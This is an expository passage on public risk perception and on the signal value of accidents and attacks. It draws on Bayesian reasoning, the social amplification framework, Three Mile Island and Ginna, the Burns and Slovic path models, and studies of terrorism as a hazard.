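Suppose there are now 1,000 plants, all run to the same standard, and the evening news reports a failure at one of them. The chance of at least one failure somewhere in a year is 63 percent if the plants are well controlled, and a failure is practically certain if they are badly controlled. A viewer who learns only that a plant has failed should therefore raise the chance of bad control from 10 percent to about 15 percent, not 69 percent. A viewer who learns that exactly one of the 1,000 plants failed all year should be greatly reassured, because badly controlled plants would have had about 20 failures.

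The news rarely covers the plants where nothing happened. Kasperson and colleagues note that the media give disproportionate coverage to rare or dramatic risks, and that people's estimates of the main causes of death are related to the coverage each cause receives. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) reports a series of experiments in which people tended to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. They also exaggerated the frequency of some causes compared with others that were equally common. Someone with estimates like these is already wrong about how common such events are, even before misreading the latest failure.

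Conversation can distort the evidence further. In a study by Jagiello and Hills (2018), *Bad News Has Wings*, people received balanced information about a topic that evoked either much dread or little, and each then passed a message to the next person in a chain. They describe how passing messages on amplifies risk as people add, drop and distort parts of the message. The person at the end of a chain could therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

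### Probability neglect

A more basic doubt is whether alarmed people are forecasting at all. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is.

His clearest evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people what they would pay to avoid taking part in a hypothetical study that carried some chance of an unpleasant result. For some people the result was a $20 penalty, and for others a short, painful but harmless electric shock. People would pay a median of $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10.

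Sunstein also ran his own experiment, in which 83 law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one of two risks and either a plain or a gruesome description of the cancer.

| Description | Average payment, risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Average payment, risk of 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71 | $194 | 173% |
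| Gruesome | $133 | $241 | 81% |

Standard theory predicts that people will pay about ten times as much to remove a risk ten times as large, but neither group's increase was close to that. The gruesome description seemed to make the students less sensitive to the size of the risk, but Sunstein acknowledges that the difference between the two groups' increases was not statistically significant. So this experiment is much stronger evidence that people handle small probabilities badly than that emotion makes the problem worse. Both experiments also used hypothetical payments.

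If people neglect probability, they can't be following the argument about new technologies, because it depends entirely on the difference between a 0.29 percent risk and a 1.4 percent risk. They would be about as frightened if the failure had raised the risk to only 0.3 percent. Their reaction might still be proportionate, but only by luck.

Sunstein describes a related habit of sorting situations into "safe" and "unsafe". In experiments on insurance, people paid little or nothing to cover a loss when its probability was below a certain threshold, and far more than the expected loss when it was above. A minor accident could push a technology over that threshold, and people who had never thought about it would then demand action almost regardless of expense. In the worked example, the failure justifies a large but limited increase in concern, to about five times the earlier level.

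Some of what Sunstein counts as neglect may be reasonable. He cites a study by the economist Kip Viscusi in which people received conflicting accounts of a danger from government and industry. They gave more weight to the more alarming account, whichever side it came from, and Viscusi called this asymmetry irrational. But an industry usually has a motive to play down its own risks, so believing its warnings and doubting its reassurances makes sense and would produce the same pattern.

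Defenders of the public reply that people care about things a death count leaves out. Kasperson and colleagues accept that intuitive judgments contain biases, but they think some reflect legitimate concerns that technical analysis neglects, such as how fairly a risk is distributed, how it came about, and whether the managers responded in time. Sunstein sees some truth in this. He agrees, for example, that governments should be particularly concerned about risks concentrated among poor people. But he doubts that such values explain most of the disagreement between experts and the public, and thinks experts are often simply better informed.

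Both sides can be right, because one defends different judgments from the ones the other attacks. A concern for fairness may be a good reason to mind one death more than another, but it doesn't justify paying nearly as much to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock as to avoid a 99 percent chance of the same shock.

Sunstein concedes that when people cannot assign probabilities at all, they might do well to focus on the worst case and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. He adds that experts and governments can do better whenever they have information about probabilities. The concession matters for new technologies because experts and governments may have very little of that information about the first plant of its kind.

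### Rip's and Rayner's criticisms

Calling a reaction excessive means comparing it with one that would have been about right. In their 1988 paper on social amplification, Kasperson and colleagues reject the obvious standard for this comparison, a "true" risk that society then distorts, because the social response partly determines the risk. Yet they also refer to biases that cause "distortions and errors", and their warning that attenuation can lead people to underestimate a danger seems to assume that the danger has a true size.

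Two sociologists objected to the framework almost at once. *It was like the Titanic*, an essay from the James Hutton Institute in Scotland, revives their criticisms. One of them, Arie Rip, asked how anyone can tell that a risk has been amplified. Anyone who says an event is getting too much attention must have some idea of the right amount, and the framework does not supply one. A researcher can count how often people mention a disease on social media, but cannot tell from the count how many mentions would be too many.

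In *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity* (1988), Steve Rayner objected to mixed metaphors. The amplifier makes a message about a risk louder, while the ripples on the pond make the risk itself grow. Rayner argued that the second meaning causes a muddle, because ignoring a danger can also make it grow. The risk of a fire at Grenfell Tower in London attracted little public attention beforehand, but it would be perverse to say that this made the building safer.

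The essay's author also sees a political danger in the word "amplified", because experts can use it to dismiss people who disagree with them about what a society should tolerate. *Social risk amplification as an attribution* (Busby and Duckett, 2012) suggests treating amplification as something people accuse one another of when they try to explain why their reactions differ. That avoids the need for a true risk, but it turns the study of amplification into a study of accusations. Measurement also remains a problem. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (2025) cites several researchers who have noted a lack of clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has occurred.

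The Bayesian account partly answers this. It needs only a person's beliefs before the event and an estimate of how likely the event was under each possibility, not a true risk. Someone who starts with the beliefs in the worked example and then puts next year's risk at 50 percent has overreacted by their own standards. *Science, Values, & Risk* describes a view, common in social science, that risk is inherently subjective. A Bayesian can accept that probabilities are degrees of belief and still hold that some changes of belief are mistakes.

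This test covers only the forecast. It cannot show which starting beliefs were reasonable, or how much people should mind a 1.4 percent risk once they agree on it. Rip's objection still applies to those questions. To use the test, researchers would have to record people's forecasts before and after an event.

Public reactions are not arbitrary. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* examined 128 hazard events and found that amplification did much to shape their social and economic impacts. Amplification also appeared to be systematically related to the characteristics of the risks and events. We would expect that if people were responding partly to evidence, but also if they reliably panicked about the same kinds of hazard.

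### Spending more to prevent high-signal accidents

Slovic concluded in his 1987 article in *Science* that because some accidents cause so much indirect damage, it may be worth spending more to prevent them than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend.

Suppose an accident would do $10 million of direct damage and then cost another $90 million in lost business and public alarm. A safety measure that removes a 1 percent yearly chance of the accident is worth $100,000 a year if we count only the direct damage, and $1 million a year if we count both. Kasperson and colleagues argue that conventional analyses leave out the indirect losses and so underestimate the overall risk. These losses count even if the public is mistaken, since a groundless panic can still put a company out of business. Sunstein makes a similar point about fear, which is unpleasant in itself and can lead to wasteful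 precautions. If reassurance doesn't work, he thinks regulation can be justified when the reduction in fear is worth the cost.

But some of the $90 million may pay for repairs that the plant badly needed. That spending is a benefit of the accident, and an agency that counts it as a loss will overspend on avoiding the bad news. Other reactions do harm. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues point out that these are by far the riskiest stages of operation. To decide how much extra to spend, an agency would have to separate the useful reactions from the harmful ones before the accident happened.

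The policy can also encourage companies to hide accidents, especially alarming ones. A company can avoid the $90 million by preventing the accident or by concealing it. Suppose that being caught would cost it a further $200 million, because people would conclude that the managers were hiding the risk. Concealment then costs less on average than disclosure whenever the chance of being caught is below 31 percent (90 divided by 290). If the public reaction would cost $400 million instead of $90 million, the threshold rises to 67 percent (400 divided by 600).

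Concealment also harms honest operators. Suppose badly controlled plants hide nine failures out of ten, while well-controlled plants report all of theirs. A badly controlled plant is then only twice as likely as a well-controlled one to report a failure in a given year, so a report should raise the estimated chance that the plant is badly controlled from 10 percent to 18 percent. People who don't know about the hiding will still put it at 69 percent, and will punish a plant that may well have reported its failure because it was properly run.

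An agency can reduce the problem by paying for things that lower the failure rate, such as better valves and more maintenance staff, and by not treating a year without bad publicity as proof of success. It can also make failures more likely to be discovered, through independent inspections and legal protection for employees who report them. These measures will probably reveal more alarming events at first, so an agency that judges itself by the number of such events has a reason not to adopt them.

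## Accidents as signs that a technology cannot be managed

An accident can lead people to conclude that nobody knows how to run a technology safely. Several beliefs may lie behind that conclusion:

- the operators do not understand the system
- the safeguards do not hold
- the people in charge are incompetent
- the people in charge are hiding something

Each of these can be true without the others, and each calls for a different remedy. Training helps operators who misread their instruments, but it doesn't fix a stuck valve. A company can replace the valve and still keep the managers who ignored reports about it. If the managers are lying, outsiders need a way to check what they say, such as inspectors stationed at the plant.

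To conclude from an accident that a technology cannot be managed, people also have to generalize from one plant to the technology as a whole. If they think only that a particular company is careless, they may be content for a better one to take over, but if they think the technology is too complicated for any company, they will expect the next operators, valves and managers to fail as well, and may accept nothing short of closing the plants.

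The reactor accident at Three Mile Island gave people at least some reason for every belief on the list.

### Three Mile Island

The plant stands on an island in the Susquehanna River, about ten miles from Harrisburg, the capital of Pennsylvania. At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped sending water to the second reactor's steam generators. Without that water, the generators could not carry heat away from the reactor, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam.

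The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, explains why the operators didn't notice that a valve was stuck open. Their instruments indicated that it had closed. No instrument measured the water level in the vessel around the core, because that vessel was normally full, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank called the pressurizer. That level was high, so they cut back the emergency cooling water to keep the tank from filling completely. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core overheated and partly melted.

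Very little radioactivity escaped in the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray and 100 to 125 a year from natural sources. In *The Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, Fabrikant (1982) reports a government projection of about one extra cancer death among the people living within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would be expected to die of cancer anyway. The main effect on health was severe but short-lived mental stress, which was worst among people living within five miles, families with young children and the plant's workers.

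The confusion outside the plant lasted longer than the confusion in the control room. Fabrikant, a radiologist who worked on the official inquiry, describes several events that would have made a resident doubt the people in charge:

- Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor demanded an investigation into an apparent three-hour delay before anyone told the state's civil defence authorities.
- On the second day the utility, Metropolitan Edison, released about 50,000 gallons of slightly contaminated waste water into the river without announcing it.
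- On the third day NRC officials in Washington mistook a radiation reading from above the plant's stack for one from outside the site, and called for everyone within 20 miles to leave.

The governor refused to order the evacuation without better evidence, but he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Many other families also chose to leave.

President Carter appointed twelve people to investigate. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the fundamental problems lay with people and organisations. The operators' training had not prepared them for a serious accident, and their written procedures were so confusing that an operator could read them as recommending the wrong action. The commission also faulted the utility, its suppliers and the NRC.

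The most damaging evidence was a memorandum by an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor system. He had noticed that operators in an earlier accident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He warned that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances, and he urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The company had sent no new instructions 13 months later, when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling.

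| Belief | Evidence from the accident | Remedies that followed |
|---|---|---|
| The operators do not understand the system | They cut back the cooling while the core was losing water | New training and staffing rules, better instruments |
| The safeguards do not hold | A relief valve stuck open | Stricter requirements for valves, circuit breakers and automatic shutdown |
| The people in charge are incompetent | Nobody acted on the engineer's warning | Programmes to share lessons between plants, more scrutiny of managers |
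| The people in charge are hiding something | The utility released waste water without an announcement | Immediate reporting of significant events, at least two resident inspectors at each plant |

Some of the evidence in the table is stronger than the rest. The accident showed clearly that the operators had misunderstood the state of the reactor, and the ignored memorandum is good evidence of poor management. The case against the safeguards is weaker, since most of the radioactivity stayed inside the plant. The commission thought the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been only a minor incident without the human failures.

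The evidence of concealment is weaker still. The waste water had no direct connection with the accident, and a utility that didn't understand its own reactor could be late with the news without meaning to hide it. Even so, the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear listed "deliberate deception" alongside equipment failure and human error in the subtitle of *TMI Truth* (2014). In *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, attributes the accident to equipment failure and the operators' inability to understand the reactor's condition.

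The commission wrote that its findings did not by themselves show that nuclear power was inherently too dangerous, and that they were no argument for building more of it either. If the country wanted nuclear power, it would have to change how companies and regulators behaved. This fairly narrow reading of the accident still supports concern about other plants. Regulators and engineers had concentrated on huge pipe breaks, which automatic equipment would have to handle, and had paid less attention to combinations of small faults, which operators have to handle using their own judgment. Small faults are also much more common. A plant that could cope with the worst pipe break might therefore be poorly prepared for the accidents it was most likely to have.

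### Opinion before and after

The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Power Coverage Focused Morbidly on Risk* reports that 58 percent of Americans polled in 1971 said they would be willing to have a nuclear plant in their community. In 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, 28 percent were willing and 63 percent were opposed. The article also notes that opinion had been turning against nuclear power throughout the 1970s, so the two polls can't show how much of the drop was due to the accident.

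The article blames much of the fear on journalists. The task force that examined the coverage for the government called the reporting on radiation "abysmally inadequate" and said that many reporters knew very little about nuclear power and concentrated on the worst case. Its chairman, David Rubin, added that confusion among government and utility officials contributed significantly to the poor coverage. So although some of the fear came from bad reporting, some came from accurate reporting of officials who did not know what was going on, and that was real evidence about how well anyone could manage a reactor accident.

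### How much of the decline was due to the accident

At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the United States had 72 operating reactors and had issued construction permits for another 92. No reactor received a construction permit after 1979. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart*, the country began turning away from nuclear energy with the accident, after which utilities cancelled dozens of orders and new regulations made the remaining projects far more expensive. *How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* claims that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and stifled innovation.

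The accident can't explain why American utilities had already cancelled many reactors and almost stopped ordering new ones before it happened. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011) note in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that the last reactor order came in 1978, and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973.

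They give several other reasons for the decline. From around 1960 until the early 1970s, demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year, fast enough to double roughly every ten years. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 it grew by about 3 percent a year, and at that rate doubling takes more than 20 years. Utilities had planned for the faster rate, so they ended up with too many power stations. They normally aimed for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than the highest expected demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30 to 41 percent more.

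Interest rates reached about 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, a serious burden for companies that had to borrow for years before a plant earned anything. Builders had also started work on some reactors with as little as 10 percent of the design complete. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers, whose investors bore the risk of cost overruns that utilities had been able to pass on to their customers. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, without any accident comparable to Three Mile Island.

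The accident did make things harder for plants already under construction. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules raised costs and caused delays. Reactors begun between 1966 and 1972 took at least about five years to build, and the minimum rose substantially for those begun in 1973 and 1974. The 1973 and 1974 plants may have been so far along in 1979 that changes were slow and expensive, while builders could modify newer projects more easily. Koomey and Hultman call this pattern suggestive but not conclusive, because demand and interest rates were also changing.

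They conclude that the other factors together did more than the accident to discourage new orders. This seems plausible, but one of their "other" factors is the industry's loss of credibility, which they attribute partly to Three Mile Island. They also mention a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, three former General Electric engineers who joined anti-nuclear organisations, and the discovery in 1981 that reversed pipes had virtually disabled the earthquake protection at the Diablo Canyon reactors. Each of these events could make people doubt the industry's competence or honesty. Some of the damage probably came from a series of warnings, of which Three Mile Island was the most famous, so it may be a mistake to consider only the effects of that accident.

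A contemporary industry estimate put the total cost of the accident at $500 billion. No one can measure such a cost directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the accident, including how many reactors utilities would have built and what other fuels would have cost. Forecasts of this could differ enormously. *How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* cites an optimistic goal of 1,000 reactors by the year 2000, about six times the number operating or holding a construction permit in 1979. Someone who takes that goal as the baseline will attribute a much larger loss to the accident than someone who starts from the order books of 1978.

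The estimate may also count useful safety improvements as losses, since the NRC says the changes after the accident made American reactors significantly safer. The $500 billion figure therefore shows that people in the industry thought the damage was immense, but not reliably what the accident cost society.

### The leak at Ginna

On 25 January 1982, a tube ruptured in a steam generator at the R. E. Ginna nuclear plant in New York State. These tubes carry hot, radioactive water from the reactor through a separate supply of water, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. When a tube breaks, radioactive water can leak into the steam side of the plant and from there into the air.

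The rupture happened at 9:25 a.m. The reactor shut down within three minutes, and the NRC (1982) found that all the safety systems had worked as required. The plant's staff telephoned the agency at 9:33, and by 10:45 the plant had entered the recovery phase. The radiation doses were far below the official guidelines, and the NRC judged the possible health effects insignificant.

| | Three Mile Island | Ginna |
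|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Part of the core melted | A steam generator tube ruptured |
| Time until the situation was clear | About four days | Under an hour and a half |
| Complaints or delays in notification | State officials complained of a three-hour delay | Staff told the NRC after eight minutes |
| Return to service | Never | May 1982 |

The first reactor at Three Mile Island may be an even better comparison. It was shut down for refuelling on the day of the accident and was not damaged, yet according to Physics Today it did not restart until 1985. Ginna, which had a broken steam generator, was running again in about four months.

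The leak drew a response, but nothing comparable to the reaction of 1979. The NRC's chairman set up a task force, and the agency sent its report to every company that owned or had applied to build a reactor of the same general type (*Transmittal of NUREG-0909 Relative to the Ginna Tube Rupture*, 1982). The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, asked the agency to impose conditions before the plant restarted. The responsible official granted part of the request and denied the rest, according to Malsch's *Review of Director's Decision DD-82-11* (1982).

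The 1984 rating studies predicted an accident's signal value (how ominous people would find it) from how dreaded and unfamiliar the hazard was. Both accidents happened at American nuclear power plants, three years apart, so a prediction based on the hazard alone would be much the same for both. To tell them apart, we have to know what each one suggested about the people and safeguards at the plant.

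The Bayesian reasoning used for the imaginary plant can show how much the handling of an accident might matter. Suppose there is again a 10 percent chance that reactors are badly controlled. Suppose also that tubes rupture three times as often at badly controlled plants, and that well-controlled plants contain 95 percent of ruptures quickly while badly controlled ones contain only half. The odds of bad control start at 1 to 9. After a quickly contained rupture they are

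(1/9) × 3 × (0.50 / 0.95) ≈ 0.175

which is a probability of about 15 percent. If the rupture gets out of hand, the last fraction becomes 0.50/0.05 and the probability rises to about 77 percent. The rupture itself is bad news in both cases, but a good response cancels most of it. The numbers are invented, and in reality people might disagree about every one of them.

Ginna also gave cause for concern. The NRC found that the most probable cause was a piece of metal left inside the steam generator during a repair in 1975, when workers cut up a large ring to remove it and missed one of the pieces. A critic could fairly question the competence of a company that left scrap metal in a nuclear plant for almost seven years. But the fault was specific, engineers could find it and look for it elsewhere, and the people on duty that morning had coped with the result.

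The comparison cannot prove that the two accidents had different consequences because they were handled differently. A partial meltdown is much more serious than a broken tube, so a theory that considered only physical damage would also predict a larger reaction to Three Mile Island. By 1982 there were also no new orders for an accident to reduce, and people may have expected less of the industry, so that another fault changed fewer minds. Nobody seems to have surveyed the public about what the leak at Ginna suggested to them, so we infer its low signal value from the mild reaction, and it would be circular to then use that value to explain the reaction.

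### A test on more than a hundred events

With a larger set of events, researchers can separate physical harm from what people infer. Renn and colleagues analysed 128 hazard events in their 1992 paper on social amplification. Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993) used 108 events in *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk*, apparently because they left out natural hazards. They chose reports from the index of *The New York Times* between 1976 and 1987, on events ranging from vaccines and plane crashes to mercury releases and nuclear accidents. Almost all the events took place in North America.

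Different people supplied different parts of the data:

| Information about each event | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| People exposed, area affected, casualties and property damage | A physicist, a chemist and a geographer at Clark University, who agreed on each score |
| News coverage | Stories in the Nexis database, including how many there were and how long they continued |
| Perceived managerial incompetence and future risk | Students at the University of Oregon |
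| Worry and willingness to act | Students at the University of Oregon |
| Political and economic impact | Twelve specialists in risk analysis, journalism, law and politics |

The students read a very short version of each story, without names, such as "Child suffers brain damage from routine vaccination." They rated each event on perceived managerial incompetence (how far it implied that the people in charge were managing risks of this type badly) and future risk (how much danger other people faced from future events of the same kind). The researchers then averaged the students' ratings for each event.

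The twelve specialists estimated how much political attention and economic damage each event had caused. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgments over several rounds of discussion. They met in groups of three, with new groups for each of three rounds, and the researchers averaged the results.

Casualties had almost nothing to do with how the students reacted. These are some of the correlations in the first set of data:

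| | Casualties | Perceived managerial incompetence | Future risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived managerial incompetence | 0.06 | – | 0.31 |
| Future risk | −0.10 | 0.31 | – |
| Worry | −0.04 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Willingness to get involved in politics | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Number of news stories | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Economic impact | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

After reading about a collision between a van and a pickup truck that killed five people, the students said they would do almost nothing to reduce the risk. They were far more willing to act after reading that the pesticide EDB (ethylene dibromide) had been found in flour and pancake mix, although that story mentioned no deaths. The EDB story also ranked in the top 5 percent for perceived incompetence. Another story about contaminated food ranked near the bottom. In that one, a company had voluntarily recalled its candy bars after finding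 salmonella in several batches, which suggested that the company was checking its products.

People may care about deaths even though the correlation was small. Most of the events had few casualties. The average casualty score was 1.71 on a scale from 1 to 9, and even a plane crash that killed 137 people scored only 4. A correlation is likely to be small when most events have nearly the same score. The events also differed in many other ways. People may care a good deal about the number of deaths when they compare two plane crashes, yet worry more about a leaking waste site than about either crash.

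### From perceived incompetence to public response

Burns and colleagues next estimated a path model, a set of equations describing how some factors influence others. They chose in advance which influences to include, then estimated a coefficient for each. If the coefficient from incompetence to public response is 0.42, an event one standard deviation above average for incompetence tends to be 0.42 standard deviations above average for public response, with the other influences held constant. "Public response" combines worry, political involvement and willingness to take action.

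The researchers repeated the exercise with new students and a new panel of specialists, then combined the two samples:

| Path | First sample | Second sample | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived managerial incompetence → public response | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Future risk → public response | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Scale of the event → public response | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Public response → impact on society | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
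| News coverage → impact on society | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Scale means how many people an event exposed to danger and how large an area it affected. Its influence on public response fell sharply in the second sample, so that part of the model is unstable. Incompetence and future risk influenced public response in both samples. Together with scale, they accounted for 71 percent of the differences in public response in the first sample. Neither casualties nor property damage had a significant direct effect on public response, so the researchers removed those links from the model.

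In the model, perceived incompetence affects society only through the public's response. We calculate its total effect by multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results. In the first sample, incompetence increases public response, and so the impact on society, both directly (0.42 × 0.50) and by raising future risk (0.18 × 0.24 × 0.50). Its total effect is about 0.23, compared with 0.17 for casualties, which can affect society directly or through news coverage.

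Burns and colleagues therefore say that judgments of competence play a more important part than casualties in predicting an event's impact. Their own tables give only mixed support for this. They also estimated the model with partial least squares, a method better suited to small samples. The same multiplication, applied to all five sets of coefficients, gives:

| Sample and method | Total effect of casualties | Total effect of perceived incompetence |
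|---|---|---|
| First, main method | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| First, partial least squares | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Second, main method | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Second, partial least squares | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Combined, main method | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Casualties have a larger effect than incompetence in both partial least squares estimates and about the same effect in a third estimate. The evidence that incompetence affects people's intended response is much more consistent, with a coefficient between 0.41 and 0.60 every time. The data therefore support the claim that people react to signs of bad management, but they don't establish that these signs affect an accident's eventual cost more than deaths do.

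In the 1992 analysis, Renn and colleagues found no significant direct path from the number of news stories to the actions students intended to take. However, the study could not properly test whether coverage affects the public. Every student read about every event in the same brief form, whether newspapers had covered it once or two thousand times, and many of the students probably knew nothing else about it. Burns and colleagues left the path out of their model for that reason. They add that leaving it out probably led the model to overstate the direct influence of coverage on society.

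The measure of future risk has a different weakness. An event has signal value only if it changes what people expect, but the students rated only how much danger there would be in future. The question about incompetence comes closer to measuring signal value, because the students had to judge what the event implied about how people manage such risks. But nobody recorded what the students had thought of the managers beforehand.

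The arrows in the model are also assumptions. Students who already disliked the chemical industry may have rated its managers as incompetent because they wanted to act against it, in which case the arrow should point the other way. The model fits the data reasonably well, but a good fit can't rule this out. An experiment could rule it out by describing the same accident to everyone but varying the account of how the managers had behaved.

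The measure of public response is only what students at one university said they would do. Most people who say they would write to a politician about a waste site never do. The impact scores are also judgments. The specialists made them after the events, and may have remembered famous events as more damaging only because they were famous.

Finally, the researchers didn't choose the events at random, and every event had appeared in *The New York Times*. The sample therefore excludes any accident that revealed very poor management but that the newspaper didn't report. The study can help explain why some reported accidents cause more alarm than others, but it cannot show how often the public misses a warning.

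## Attacks as signs of a hostile actor

The reactor failure at Three Mile Island was an accident, so people who wanted to know what might happen next asked about valves, training and managers. After an attack, they also have to ask about the attacker. *Public Response to a Near‐Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario Varying in Causal Attributions* (Cui, Rosoff and John, 2018) presented people with a scenario in which a nuclear plant narrowly avoids a serious loss of coolant. Some read that the cause was a software failure, and others that it was an earthquake or a cyberattack by terrorists. The near miss is the same in every version, but the cause changes what people can expect next. Engineers can correct the software, and a near miss doesn't make another earthquake more likely, but terrorists who came close may well try again.

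### The attacker and the tool

An attack can reveal several things about the person or group behind it:

- they intend to do harm
- they have the means to do it
- they may try again
- they will adapt to whatever defences people put up

A single attack shows that the attackers wanted to do harm and had the means at least once, though they may have used up their only bomb. It is weaker evidence of whether they will try again or adapt. Whether they try again depends on what they want. Someone with a grudge against one employer may be finished, while a group that demands the release of prisoners has a reason to continue until they are freed. Adaptation is the hardest to judge, because people have to see how the attackers respond to a new defence.

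Accidents have no equivalent of intent or adaptation. Corrosion does not move to another pipe because inspectors are watching this one.

An attack can also show that a technology is easy to use for harm. The Tylenol poisonings of 1982 showed that somebody was willing to kill strangers and that anyone could open a bottle of capsules and put it back on the shelf. *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events* (Slovic and Weber, 2002) reports that the seven deaths led to more than 125,000 stories in print and cost the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, over a billion dollars. The police never solved the case. Catching the poisoner would have removed one danger, but only tamper-evident packaging could make it harder for someone else to do the same.

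When people are mainly worried about the attacker, the obvious response is to find and stop that person, but restricting or redesigning the tool makes more sense if the tool is their main worry. People who hear of a fraud committed with an AI system face the same choice.

Suppose people expect an attacker to strike twice more in the coming year unless someone makes an arrest. They also expect 0.3 attacks by others who have now seen how easy it is. Restricting the tool would halve the attacks by others, but the original attacker would simply switch to another weapon. The expected number of attacks is then:

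| | Attacker still free | Attacker caught |
|---|---|---|
| Tool unrestricted | 2.30 | 0.30 |
| Tool restricted | 2.15 | 0.15 |

The arrest prevents two attacks and the restriction prevents 0.15. But if the attack has inspired enough imitators that people expect five attacks by others, the restriction prevents 2.5 and is worth more than the arrest. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the burden a restriction places on everyone who uses the tool harmlessly.

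### Terrorism as a hazard

Slovic had studied hazards such as reactors and pesticides for decades before the attacks of 11 September 2001 led him to study terrorism. He and Weber describe floods and earthquakes as "games against nature". Industrial accidents such as the one at Bhopal are similar because people can predict only their probability. Terrorism involves "an intelligent and motivated opponent", so they place it in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

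Suppose a city has two bridges, and each has a 1 percent chance of collapsing from wear this year. Strengthening one roughly halves the chance of losing a bridge. But if the danger is a bomber who wants to destroy either bridge, guarding one may only lead the bomber to attack the other. Guards can still help by deterring the bomber or making the attack harder, but nobody can estimate how much from the bridges' maintenance records.

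In *Terrorism as Hazard* (2002), Slovic argues that models of terrorists' minds are too crude to predict precisely where, when and how the next attacks will happen. He considers "vulnerability analysis" better suited, which means looking for places where an attack could do great damage and relying less on how often attacks have happened.

This uncertainty is one reason an attack can rightly change a forecast a great deal. In the Bayesian example of the new plant, a failure raised the expected risk most when people were least sure of the failure rate. People are rarely sure how many hostile groups exist or what they can do. Slovic and Weber use signal value to explain the strong public response to terrorism. They suggest that because people see terrorism as poorly understood and catastrophic, an incident anywhere in the world may seem an omen of disaster everywhere. They were confident that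 the attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters that followed would score extremely high on both dread risk and unknown risk, although they knew of no survey that had measured this.

Their paper also describes "single action bias", a tendency to take one step against a danger and then stop, perhaps because that step relieves the fear. One repair may be enough for a faulty valve, but an airport that bans box cutters because hijackers used them has done little about an opponent who is already considering another method.

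### The theme-park scenarios

Burns and Slovic compared accidents and attacks directly. The University of Oregon describes a 2004 survey in which students in the San Diego area responded to 16 scenarios, all set in a local theme park. Each student read a randomly assigned scenario and answered questions about how risky it seemed and what they would probably do. A National Academies presentation lists what the researchers varied:

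| Feature | Terrorist scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Explosion or infectious disease | Explosion or infectious disease |
| Motive | To free prisoners, or only to spread fear | Unintentional, or intentional |
| Victims | Government officials or tourists | Government officials or tourists |
| Aggravating feature | Suicide attack or not | Negligence or not |
| Casualties | 0, 15 or 495 | 0, 15 or 495 |

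The students' answers depended most on whether the event was terrorism and which mechanism caused the harm, then on whether suicide or negligence was involved, and then on the motive and the victims. The number of casualties, which ranged from none to almost 500, made little difference once the researchers had accounted for these features.

The mechanism of an attack affects how much people worry, though this is easy to overlook. An explosion is over in seconds, but after the release of an infectious disease people may wonder for weeks who is carrying it. That worry comes from the weapon rather than from anyone's intentions, so the results support treating concern about the actor and concern about the weapon separately.

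Some of the non-terrorism scenarios were deliberate crimes, such as a criminal blowing up part of a theme park, so comparing terrorism with everything else is not quite the same as comparing attacks with accidents. The word "terrorism" may have suggested an organised group, further attacks, or September 11, which was only three years earlier. Motive mattered less than one might expect if intent alone explained the students' answers, but the motive factor also included the difference between two kinds of terrorist, so its lower ranking is not conclusive.

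Sixteen scenarios also cannot cover all 96 combinations of the features in the table and whether the event was terrorism. The experiment therefore shows which features mattered overall, but it is less informative about comparisons between specific events, such as a negligent accident and a suicide bombing.

### The same harm with and without intent

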